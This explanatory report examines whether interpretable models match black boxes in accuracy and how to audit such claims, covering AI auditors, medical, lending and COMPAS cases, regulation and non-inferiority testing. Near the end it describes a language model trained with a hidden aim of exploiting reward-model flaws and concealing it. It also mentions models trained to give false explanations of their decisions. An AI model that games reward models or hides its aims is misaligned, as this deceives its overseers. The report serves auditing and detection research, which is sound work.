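Self-reports have some value, since the education workers who told Bell and colleagues that they were confused also did worse at predicting most of the models' answers. But neither self-reports nor ratings of concept names, like those that people gave for Steerling's concepts, can replace a test of whether people find faults.

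Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which machine learning practitioners, as well as lay users, trusted interpretability tools too much and misjudged the model or its data despite the extra information the tools provided.

### AI systems as auditors

Language models can now do some of this checking. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained logistic regressions (linear models for yes-no outcomes), EBMs, boosted trees and neural networks on records from a large stroke trial. All predicted patients' outcomes about equally well, with AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794.

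Liu and Yang then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies and mixed them with the eight clean models. Some copies predicted too little risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could invent patients and see each model's predictions for them but couldn't look inside the models.

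GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the same logistic regression, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. GPT-6 Astra found every flaw in the neural networks and boosted trees without reading either kind of model.

GPT-6 Astra also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real features of the model but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports matched nothing the researchers could find. It reported an average of 22.5 problems per audit for EBMs and 19.0 for boosted trees, but only 4.1 for neural networks and 1.5 for logistic regressions. EBMs and boosted trees change their predictions in small steps, and GPT-6 Astra reported many of those steps as faults. It listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of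 clean models, so a person still has to check the list.

A short program written for the task found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew which three kinds to look for. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra also listed the three kinds, so the model might do worse on a kind that wasn't listed.

Because Liu and Yang added the flaws to the models' outputs, someone who read only an EBM's own curves would have found nothing wrong. A lender could create the same problem by giving an auditor a clean, readable model and adjusting its scores afterwards. Auditors of readable models therefore also need to test the system that makes the decisions.

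An earlier study by the same researchers, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), compared seeing a network's weights with only querying it. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, and it did as well with queries alone as with the weights. Without the tool, it had to read the weights as text, and it found one kind of relationship in only one of three runs on a network with 3,457 weights. The largest network tested had 38,401 weights, so the result may not apply to models with billions.

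Auditors can also ask a language model to explain the rule behind its decisions. *Pando* (2026) describes models trained to give false explanations, such as one that decides by whether logging is on, though its explanation refers to the user's access to tools. If a model's explanation is accurate and detailed enough, questioning the model can reveal as much as examining its internals.

### The case for expert readers

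People who favour interpretable models can accept these findings and reply that the studies tested the wrong people at the wrong stage. Participants in Bell and colleagues' studies spent about ten minutes on the questions. A bank's specialists could spend days on a model before anyone used it, and they would know what a plausible effect of debt looks like. If they corrected a fault then, it could not affect any later applicant, whereas someone who reviews individual decisions has to notice the fault every time.

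The apartment study supports this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the one-bedroom apartments with extra bathrooms after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms. They add that a black box would have been harder to debug in such detail. Their participants missed a fault that specialists had found by reading the same model. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents a tool that lets doctors edit a GAM's curves when they find a pattern that could harm patients, such as the one that made asthma look protective in a model of pneumonia risk.

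Expertise isn't always enough to catch a faulty model, though. Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients in nine written cases with the help of AI predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and explanations, but fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model. The explanations did not prevent this drop, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

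*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a smaller study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The last gain was not significant.

The clinicians and neurosurgeons saw explanations of single predictions and could not read a whole model in advance. These results cast doubt on whether experts will notice a bad reason when they see one, but don't test the kind of review that advocates of interpretable models have in mind. An experiment to test it would give specialists several days to look for planted faults in a readable model and in an equally accurate black box that they could query freely.

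## Evidence from medicine, credit and criminal justice

Most published cases of readable models in hospitals, lending and courts are retrospective tests, in which researchers run models on old records with known outcomes. These tests can show that a readable model would have predicted as well as a black box, but not what happens once doctors or lenders act on the predictions, because their actions change who gets treatment or a loan. Reports of models in actual use can show those effects, but few include a black box for comparison.

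### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one data set, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

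A separate, readable method had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, which worried the project's researchers. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could send people with asthma home without the care that had protected them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers could have repaired this fault in the neural networks, but rejected the networks because they didn't know what other faults there might be. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

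Caruana and colleagues then ran a retrospective study of the project's records of 14,199 patients, holding back 4,352 for testing. They also predicted which patients in a much larger data set would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
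| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GAM with pair terms, which has the same form as an EBM, came first on pneumonia and nearly tied with LogitBoost on the other task. The table leaves out neural networks, but Caruana and colleagues mention that the old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records. That would put the networks at about 0.86, level with the best additive model.

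In the pneumonia model, which had 56 terms, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients got earlier or more aggressive care. The readable rules of the 1990s had not included chest pain or heart disease, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on this work. The speaker believed that the old networks had learned both patterns without anyone noticing. Reading one model is therefore a poor way to audit another, even if both were trained on the same records.

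Some curves reflected how hospitals keep records. For 91% of patients, the recorded heart rate was 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A reader who didn't know this would badly misunderstand the curve, so an auditor needs to know how staff filled in the data as well as how to read the plot.

A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. This would probably lower the model's AUC on the old records, because the test patients with asthma also got intensive care. Caruana's talk slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), call the original model correct for insurers, who need to know how patients fare under the usual care, but say it needs repair before it guides treatment. A hospital that uses the repaired model for its safety but quotes the AUC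 of 0.8576 is reporting the accuracy of the original model.

### A seizure score in hospital use

The clearest medical case of observed use is 2HELPS2B, a scorecard that estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients from a recording of their brain activity (an EEG). Its developers, who included Rudin, fitted it with RiskSLIM. The card gives 2 points for brief bursts of rhythmic activity and 1 point for each of five other signs, such as a previous seizure or a pattern that repeats more than twice a second. The risk is

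1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

The risk is about 5% for a patient with no points, 27% for one with 2 points and 73% for one with 4. Doctors use the score to decide how long to keep monitoring a patient. It is short enough to memorise, and its name is a reminder of the six items.

The use of 2HELPS2B shows that doctors will adopt a model produced by a program and can calculate its score at the bedside. It doesn't show that the model is as accurate as a black box, because the hospitals didn't use a black-box score for half of their patients as a comparison. An auditor can recompute the total in seconds but has to review the EEG with a specialist to check that the recorded signs were there.

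### Intensive care and lymphoma

*Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2024) used a public database of intensive-care records to compare how well GAMs and black boxes predict whether patients will die and how long they will stay. The GAMs' AUCs were 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points lower than those of the best black boxes, and the loss stayed small even for models that used only 2.2% of the inputs.

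A hospital that had set a margin of 1 point in advance would accept all of these GAMs, but one with a margin of 0.5 points would reject some. Bohlen and colleagues call the models completely interpretable, which refers to the curves. This test was also retrospective, so it doesn't show whether seeing the curves would help doctors make better decisions.

FlowXAI, a system from July 2026, uses readable decision logic to help classify B-cell lymphomas, which are cancers of white blood cells, from measurements of markers on individual cells. Its developers tested it on 19,493 blood samples and on a separate set from another center that used different markers. It performed about as well as a deep learning system while needing roughly a hundredth as many training samples.

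FlowXAI also reports how far a doctor can trust each result, and it did better than the neural network on the cases it marked as confident. That comparison would be fair only if the network could also set aside its least certain cases. The markers used couldn't clearly separate some types of lymphoma. All the tests were retrospective, and the developers say FlowXAI still needs a prospective trial, which would follow new patients while doctors use the system.

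### Two results from lending

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 records of homeowners who had taken out credit lines and challenged teams to build a black box and explain it. A team at Duke University that included Rudin built a readable model instead. The model sorted the inputs into ten groups, such as those about late payments, calculated a small additive score for each group, and combined the ten scores in a weighted sum to estimate risk. The team found it about as accurate as the black boxes they tried, and FICO gave them a special award, though not the main prize.

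The contest tested models retrospectively on people who had already received credit, so it doesn't show how either kind of model would treat people whom lenders usually refuse. One input was also a ready-made risk estimate that combined other markers. A reader of the Duke model can see how much that estimate counts but not how it was calculated.

In a more recent retrospective test, however, a neural network outperformed logistic regression. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared the two on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and the neural network 0.792, a difference of 0.058 that few lenders would consider small.

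But some readable models are stronger than plain logistic regression, which gives each input a straight-line effect on the log-odds. Unless someone transforms the inputs first, it can't represent a risk that climbs steeply up to a certain debt and then levels off, whereas an EBM can. TabArena's ratings imply that an EBM should beat a linear model on about four out of five classification datasets. Alcarva's summary of results gives no figure for an EBM or any other GAM, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from requiring a readable model rather than from requiring straight-line effects.

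The logistic regression also had a poor Brier score, which Alcarva reports as 0.162. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default and 0 for repayment), so lower is better. If the default rate in the test data was also 15.2%, predicting 15.2% for everyone would score 0.152 × 0.848 = 0.129. The model ranked borrowers much better than chance, but its probabilities must have been far off. A lender that refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 12% would have to correct them first.

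An auditor reading the weights would also have missed a fairness problem. Neither ethnicity nor any other sensitive attribute was an input, yet the logistic regression approved a disadvantaged group at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. The neural network's ratio was worse, at 0.58. One model corrected during training had a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, both better than the uncorrected logistic regression's. Whichever kind of model a lender uses, an auditor can find such gaps only by comparing decisions across groups.

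### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's best-known example from criminal justice is the rule list that matched COMPAS on records from Broward County. A program called CORELS produced it by searching through short rule lists, much as GOSDT searches through trees, and proving that no other list scored better on the training data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
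- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check the prediction in a few seconds, unlike a COMPAS score.

This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence that readable models match black boxes. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on these records. Police arrested about 45% of the people again within two years, so always predicting "no arrest" would have been right 55% of the time. COMPAS is only 10 points better than that, so a rule list can match it and still fall far short of the best possible model. The list also gives only a yes or no, while COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10 that can separate moderate from high risk.

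In Heile and colleagues' tests on COMPAS data, a single sparse tree came within about 0.3 percentage points of XGBoost. This comparison with a tuned black box is much better evidence of equal accuracy on these inputs than the match with COMPAS is. But both models predict arrests, and police don't catch everyone who commits a crime, so the result doesn't show that either model identifies dangerous people.

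CORELS was tested on past data, while COMPAS is in use. Rudin says opaque models have already led to people being wrongly denied parole. A published rule would make such errors easier to find, but only for prisoners who could also see the answers staff had entered about them.

### What laws and supervisors require

Lawmakers and regulators have set standards for some of these decisions. The table covers four texts that a seller of "auditable" models might cite.

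| Text | Who gets the information | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on credit refusals | The applicant | The main reasons for the refusal | In force |
| US guidance on model risk | The bank | Testing, validation and monitoring | Issued in April 2026, not enforceable |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | How to interpret and use the output | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
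| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies from August 2026, but possibly without effect until December 2027 |

US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore give "debt" as a reason without telling the applicant that a debt of 39% of income would have been low enough.

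The comment also lets lenders pick the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. Suppose the applicant with one missed payment has these scores in an EBM, where higher means riskier.

| Input | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | +0.55 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
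| Missed payments | +0.30 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Years in job | −0.35 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

When the person is compared with all applicants, debt is the main reason, at 0.50 above average, and missed payments come second, at 0.25. When the comparison is with applicants who narrowly passed, missed payments come first, at 0.25, and debt second, at 0.15. Both methods are acceptable, so two lenders using the same readable model could correctly give the same person different main reasons.

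The CFPB (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. On May 12, 2025, it withdrew the circular containing that statement (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give accurate reasons remains because it comes from the regulation and its official comments. A lender may use a black box as long as its method for finding the reasons is accurate.

Bank supervisors care whether a model works. On April 17, 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance covers how banks test models, check that the theory behind them is sound, compare predictions with outcomes and monitor models in use. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that assesses loan applications. It sets no enforceable standards, and ignoring it "will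 not result in supervisory criticism", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks. The agencies also withdrew older guidance on how to examine credit-scoring models.

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including most that score people's creditworthiness. The Act's *Article 13* requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to understand the output. This helps a bank that buys a scoring system, but the article doesn't require anything to be disclosed to a refused applicant, and it doesn't define how much transparency is sufficient.

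The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit, policing and courts, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring system for years without meeting Article 13.

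Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that significantly affect them, if the decision relied on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were postponed until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

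None of these texts defines "fully auditable" or requires a rule that a person can read in full. A lender with the 500-tree ensemble could satisfy all four by validating the ensemble, giving its staff instructions for interpreting the score, and sending applicants accurate reasons, without anyone reading the 3,500 tests. A lender with the five-leaf tree could still break the US rules by telling an applicant only that they had failed to reach a qualifying score. That reason is insufficient under Regulation B, which governs these notices, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

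## How to test a claim of equal accuracy and full auditability

No law defines "fully auditable", so anyone checking a seller's claim has to design the test. Suppose a company offers a bank a readable model for loan decisions and calls it fully auditable and as accurate as any black box. Before anyone sees a result, the tester, whether the bank, a regulator or a journalist, should write down which models to compare and on which data, how much accuracy the bank is willing to lose, and how complex the readable model may be.

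Brom and Weigang (2026) show a good way to report such a test in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. They audited two AI models that choose between answers written by the user, and labeled each finding by whether they had planned the analysis before seeing the data. Readers can then give less weight to findings from unplanned analyses.

### Choosing the rival and the data

The test should compare the interpretable model with the most accurate black box the bank could buy or build. In late 2026 that means a well-tuned boosted ensemble and at least one of the foundation models at the top of TabArena. A seller who reports only a comparison with a random forest has used a weaker baseline.

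The interpretable and black-box models also both need adequate tuning. Heile and colleagues gave XGBoost, random forests and EBMs up to 12 hours of automatic tuning for each split of the data, but tried only seven settings for their single tree. A tree has less to tune, so the difference may not matter much, but any effect would make the tree look worse. A sensible rule is to tune each model until its validation score stops improving and to publish how long that took.

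Nobody should use the test data for tuning, because doing so can make a model look more accurate than it is. If 200 versions of a model were equally accurate and their test scores varied independently with a standard deviation of about half a point, the best score would overstate their accuracy by about 1.4 points. To prevent this, Molnar and colleagues recommend nested resampling, which uses an inner round of splits to choose the settings and an outer round to measure accuracy on cases that the inner round never used.

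The tester should also look for inputs that reveal the outcome. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models on a US health survey to recognise people who had had a heart attack. With all 39 inputs, every model had an AUC of about 0.89. Two of those inputs, a past diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, may well have come after the heart attack. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. A loan file could contain a similar input, such as a note that the bank had passed the account to debt collectors.

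It also matters which version of a data set each side used. Erickson and colleagues found that benchmarks often used the same name for tables with different inputs or even different outcomes, so the published scores couldn't be compared.

### Test cases that a model has already seen

A pretrained model's training data may include the test cases, a problem known as contamination. Language models are trained on huge amounts of web text, which can include public benchmarks and their answers. Tabular foundation models have the same problem if they were trained on real public tables. Contamination makes the black box look better than it is, so a good readable model could fail the test unfairly. It can also help the seller, who may have spent years adjusting a method to the same few public data sets.

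Ordinary training data can overlap with test data too. Brom and Weigang found and removed 240 exact copies of test sentences from a standard training set of 11,514. A search for exact copies misses reworded ones, so the safest test cases are unpublished and arose after the developers had finished all the models. A bank, for example, can use its own recent loans.

The bank may have to wait two years for the outcomes. In the meantime, *Suitability Filter* (2025) proposes estimating how likely the model is to be right about each new case, then testing whether the average likelihood has dropped by more than a set margin. Inaccurate estimates can make the test result wrong.

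Brom and Weigang also ran a simple check for a related problem. They gave one of their models, Laya, five possible answers and no text. Before training on the task, Laya picked the right answer 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. After training, it was right 42% of the time, apparently because it had learned which answers were common in the training data. Accuracy gained this way can disappear when the mix of cases changes.

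### Setting the margin

The margin δ is the largest loss of accuracy the buyer will accept. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) describes the margin in clinical trials as what an investigator would give up in return for other benefits of the new treatment, such as lower cost or fewer side effects. For the bank, the benefit is a model its staff and auditors can read. If the bank decides 10,000 applications a year and a wrong decision costs $5,000 on average, a loss of half a percentage point means 50 more mistakes and $250,000 a year. The bank can then decide whether a readable model is worth that much.

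*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) likewise recommends a margin tied to a real requirement over a round number. Brom and Weigang used 2 points for a weaker reason. They admit that their 2,000 test cases were too few to support a smaller margin, and they advise using a smaller one where errors are more serious.

A seller who sets the equivalence margin after seeing the results can always choose one wide enough for the model to pass, so an ordinary equivalence test is not valid in that situation. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods that remain valid when the margin is set this way.

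### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Sellers often support a claim of equal accuracy by reporting that they found no significant difference. This means only that the data are compatible with no difference. They may also be compatible with a large one, especially in a small test, so a seller who wanted this result could get it by using fewer cases.

Non-inferiority testing puts the burden of proof on the seller. The readable model passes if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the black box's lead is below δ. To calculate it, the tester runs both models on the same n cases and counts those that only the black box got right (b) and those that only the readable model got right (c):

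lead = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

upper limit = lead + 1.96 × standard error

The table works this out for a large and a small test with the same lead.

| | 10,000 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the black box is right | 420 | 42 |
| Only the readable model is right | 380 | 38 |
| Black box's lead, in percentage points | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Standard error | 0.28 | 0.89 |
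| 95% interval | −0.15 to 0.95 | −1.35 to 2.15 |
| Result at δ = 1 point | Pass | Fail |
| Result at δ = 0.5 points | Fail | Fail |

Both intervals include zero, so the seller could report "no significant difference" after either test. But only the large test supports a claim of equal accuracy, and only for a buyer who accepts a loss of 1 point. A fail means only that the seller hasn't ruled out the possibility that the black box is better by more than δ.

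Passing at a small margin takes a lot of data. If the lead stayed at 0.40 points, the seller would need about 307,000 cases to pass at a margin of 0.5, because that leaves only 0.1 points for uncertainty. If the two models were equally accurate and disagreed this often, about 25,000 cases would give an 80% chance of passing.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. If some borrowers appear several times, the real uncertainty is usually larger. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) covers tests for such clustered data, including a comparison between an established model and a more interpretable one.

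### "Indistinguishable" results for deferring trees

Heile and colleagues' hybrid defers its hardest cases to an XGBoost model that they retrained for those cases and then shortened. They compared this model with the original XGBoost on the deferred cases from ten data sets and called the two indistinguishable because the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. The table shows results for five of the ten data sets.

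| Data set | Retrained minus original, 95% interval in points | Largest plausible lead of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | −0.29 to 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Census income | −0.48 to 0.12 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS | −1.32 to 1.64 | 1.32 |
| Madeline | −4.91 to 2.02 | 4.91 |
| Jasmine | −7.34 to 3.95 | 7.34 |

The result on phishing websites is strong evidence that retraining and shortening the model reduced accuracy very little. On Jasmine, a data set from a machine learning contest, the original model could be more than 7 points more accurate, a gap few buyers would accept. The published percentages imply that this comparison used only 177 cases. Five of the ten data sets pass with a margin of 1 point.

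The Jasmine interval covers only the cases the trees deferred, about 6% of the test set, so even a loss of 7.34 points on those would lower the hybrid's overall accuracy by about 0.4 points. It also compares two black boxes, so it can't show whether the readable trees are accurate enough. Overall, the hybrid was right on 81.6% of Jasmine cases and XGBoost on 82.1%. To test that difference properly, an outsider would need to know how often each was right when the other was wrong.

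### One model or a whole method

The bank is buying one finished model, so it can test that model and its rival once each. A seller who claims that a *method* matches black boxes needs results from several training runs, because many training programs make random choices and a second run can produce a noticeably better or worse model.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, split the uncertainty into these two sources. If σ² is the variance between runs, v the variance from having a limited number of test cases and r the number of runs, the variance of a method's average score is

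(σ² + v) / r

when each run has its own test sample. More test cases reduce only v, so a huge test set can't make up for having trained each model twice.

Knopov had earlier compared two ways of training a neural network, with two runs of each. Their average AUCs were within 0.006 of each other, but the test could not confirm that the methods were equivalent within 0.01. With so few runs, it had only about a 3% chance of confirming this. Knopov and Shvai calculate that raising the chance to 80% would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

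### Subgroups and later years

A black box with a small average lead can have a much larger lead in a subgroup. In the worked example with 10,000 cases, it might lead by 3 points among 1,000 self-employed applicants and by 0.11 points among everyone else. The tester should name the important groups in advance and apply the same rule to each. Smaller groups have wider intervals, so a seller may pass overall but lack enough data to pass in each group.

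In their survey study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues follow most of this protocol. They set a margin of 0.005 in AUC beforehand and compared an EBM with nine other models, using the records of 442,067 people. Without the two suspicious inputs, the EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, and the best of the other models, the foundation model TabICL, had 0.8440. The EBM met the margin against all nine. They also trained versions that used only the 34 inputs found in both years' main questionnaires and tested them, unchanged, on 430,755 people from the following year's survey. The EBM's AUC fell from 0.8411 to 0.8395 and TabICL's from 0.8420 to 0.8411.

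At a cutoff meant to catch 85% of heart attacks, the EBM caught 89.0% of men's and 75.4% of women's. XGBoost had nearly the same gap, so the EBM's readability was not the cause. The researchers cut the EBM's gap to about 1 percentage point by editing its curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex, though separate cutoffs for men and women worked about as well.

This is good evidence that a readable model was accurate enough for this task, but matching the more complex models was easy here. Plain logistic regression scored 0.8405, so complexity hardly helped. The foundation models were also older, so a buyer today would have to repeat the comparison with their successors.

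### Checking that people can audit the model

The tester should fix a limit on complexity before the seller fits the final model, or the seller can keep adding leaves until the accuracy is high enough. Molnar and colleagues point out that no single definition of interpretability suits every context, so the limit depends on who will read the model. For loan officers, it might be ten leaves, or 15 curves and five heatmaps, all with inputs the officers can explain. The same version of the model must meet the limit and pass the accuracy test.

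Next, the tester draws decisions at random from the bank's records and recomputes them from the published rule. If 299 decisions all match, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of decisions depart from the rule, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. This check would probably expose a seller who publishes a model and then adjusts many of its scores. The tester can run it only if the bank keeps complete logs.

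Then the tester removes every part that nobody can name or read and measures the accuracy of what is left. Depending on the design, this could mean replacing the black box at the end of a hybrid, or rounding concept scores to yes or no to stop leakage. If the model passes the accuracy test only with the unreadable parts, it isn't fully auditable. The loss of accuracy can be large. Brom and Weigang tried an additive design that would have made a text model's explanations exact, but it lowered accuracy by about 30 points.

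Some sellers will offer post-hoc explanations instead. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested two such methods on their EBM, whose rule is known. LIME's list of the ten most important inputs shared only about six with the true list. The rank correlation between KernelSHAP's ranking and the true one rose from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500.

The last step is to test whether auditors can find planted faults. Someone outside the audit makes copies of the model, hides a fault in some of them and mixes these with clean copies. The auditors aren't told how many faults there are or what kind. A second group should audit copies of an equally accurate black box, prepared in the same way. The tester then reports the share of faults each group found and its false alarms. A small trial gives only a rough estimate, since auditors who found 18 of 20 faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from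 68% to 99%.

### Planted faults in language models

In the stroke-trial experiment, an AI auditor found 69 of 72 faults in small models by querying them. Hidden aims in language models are much harder to find. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

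The planted aim was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Developers added invented documents to the training text. These documents described 52 such flaws, supposedly discovered at Oxford, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

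Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave the same model to an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with a new tool called a natural language autoencoder. The tool starts as two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of the model's internal numbers into a short text, and the second estimates the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards texts that make the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't directly reward texts for being true. Some include false details, such as the name of a king the prompt never mentioned.

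An audit succeeded only if the report showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws of reward models. The new tool let the auditor do this without seeing any training data. Dubach (2026) reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that audits with the tool succeeded 12–15% of the time, four to five times the rate of the alternatives. That is progress on a hard task, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. The tool also didn't help the auditor find significantly more odd habits.

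When the auditor could search the text from the first stage of training, it often found the invented documents almost at once, and the new tool didn't help. The auditor did worse when it could search the data from every stage, because it expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched there.

### What auditors can see

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor's access limits the quality of the audit. They distinguish between querying a system, examining its inner workings, and seeing related material such as training data and documentation.

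| Access | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Queries | Measure accuracy and search for faults by trial and error |
| The model itself | Read the rule, recompute decisions and remove parts |
| Training data, documents and logs | Trace a fault to its cause and replay past decisions |

Brom and Weigang could run one model, Laya, on their own computers, but they could only query the other, Jev, which rounds its probabilities to two decimals. For 71% to 79% of the test sentences, Jev returned a probability of at least 0.995. At that level, rounding can hide the effect of removing a word. When they repeated the same queries, about 5% of the probabilities changed by more than 0.01. Querying Jev with combinations of words from all the sentences cost only $2.51 in total.

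Querying a model is enough to test a claim of equal accuracy if the tester supplies the cases, but it can't establish full auditability because the auditor never sees the model's rule.

### Who does the testing

The developers of the deferring trees and Steerling also ran the published tests of them. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a developer chooses the competing models and the data, and knows its own model better than the others. In the autoencoder study, Anthropic built the faulty model, the tool and the AI auditor, and another Claude model graded the reports. Anthropic's researchers checked the grader against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The company has released an open replication of the faulty model, so outsiders can run their own audits.

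Benchmark developers can have conflicts of interest too. TabArena's team includes employees of Amazon Web Services, which develops the benchmark's reference system, and of Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN. The team publishes its code and the models' predictions, so others can check the rankings.

Independent tests with a margin set in advance are less common. Bin Tareaf and colleagues work at universities and a hospital, used an EBM that others had developed, and declare no competing interests. Their result supports equal accuracy on data from one survey, but they didn't test whether people could find faults in the model. Brom and Weigang, who work at public institutions in Brasília, got a clearly negative result for their additive text model.

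### Checklist

| Ask the seller for | Reject or suspend the claim if |
|---|---|
| A dated plan with δ, the data and the complexity limit | The seller chose any of these after seeing results |
| Results against tuned boosted trees and a leading foundation model | The rival is weak, old or poorly tuned |
| Recent, unpublished test cases | The developers could have trained or tuned on them |
| A list of inputs and when staff recorded each one | An input could reveal the outcome |
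| The 95% interval for the black box's lead | The upper limit is δ or more |
| The same interval for each important group and for a later period | Any upper limit is δ or more |
| Several training runs, if the claim is about a method | The seller trained each model only once or twice |
| The full rule, within the complexity limit | The accuracy figure belongs to another version |
| 299 randomly chosen decisions with their inputs | The rule gives a different answer for any of them |
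| Accuracy without the unnamed or unreadable parts | What remains fails the accuracy test |
| A blind trial with planted faults | Auditors miss many faults or raise too many false alarms |
| The names of those who paid for, ran and graded the tests | The seller controlled the tests and nobody else can repeat them |
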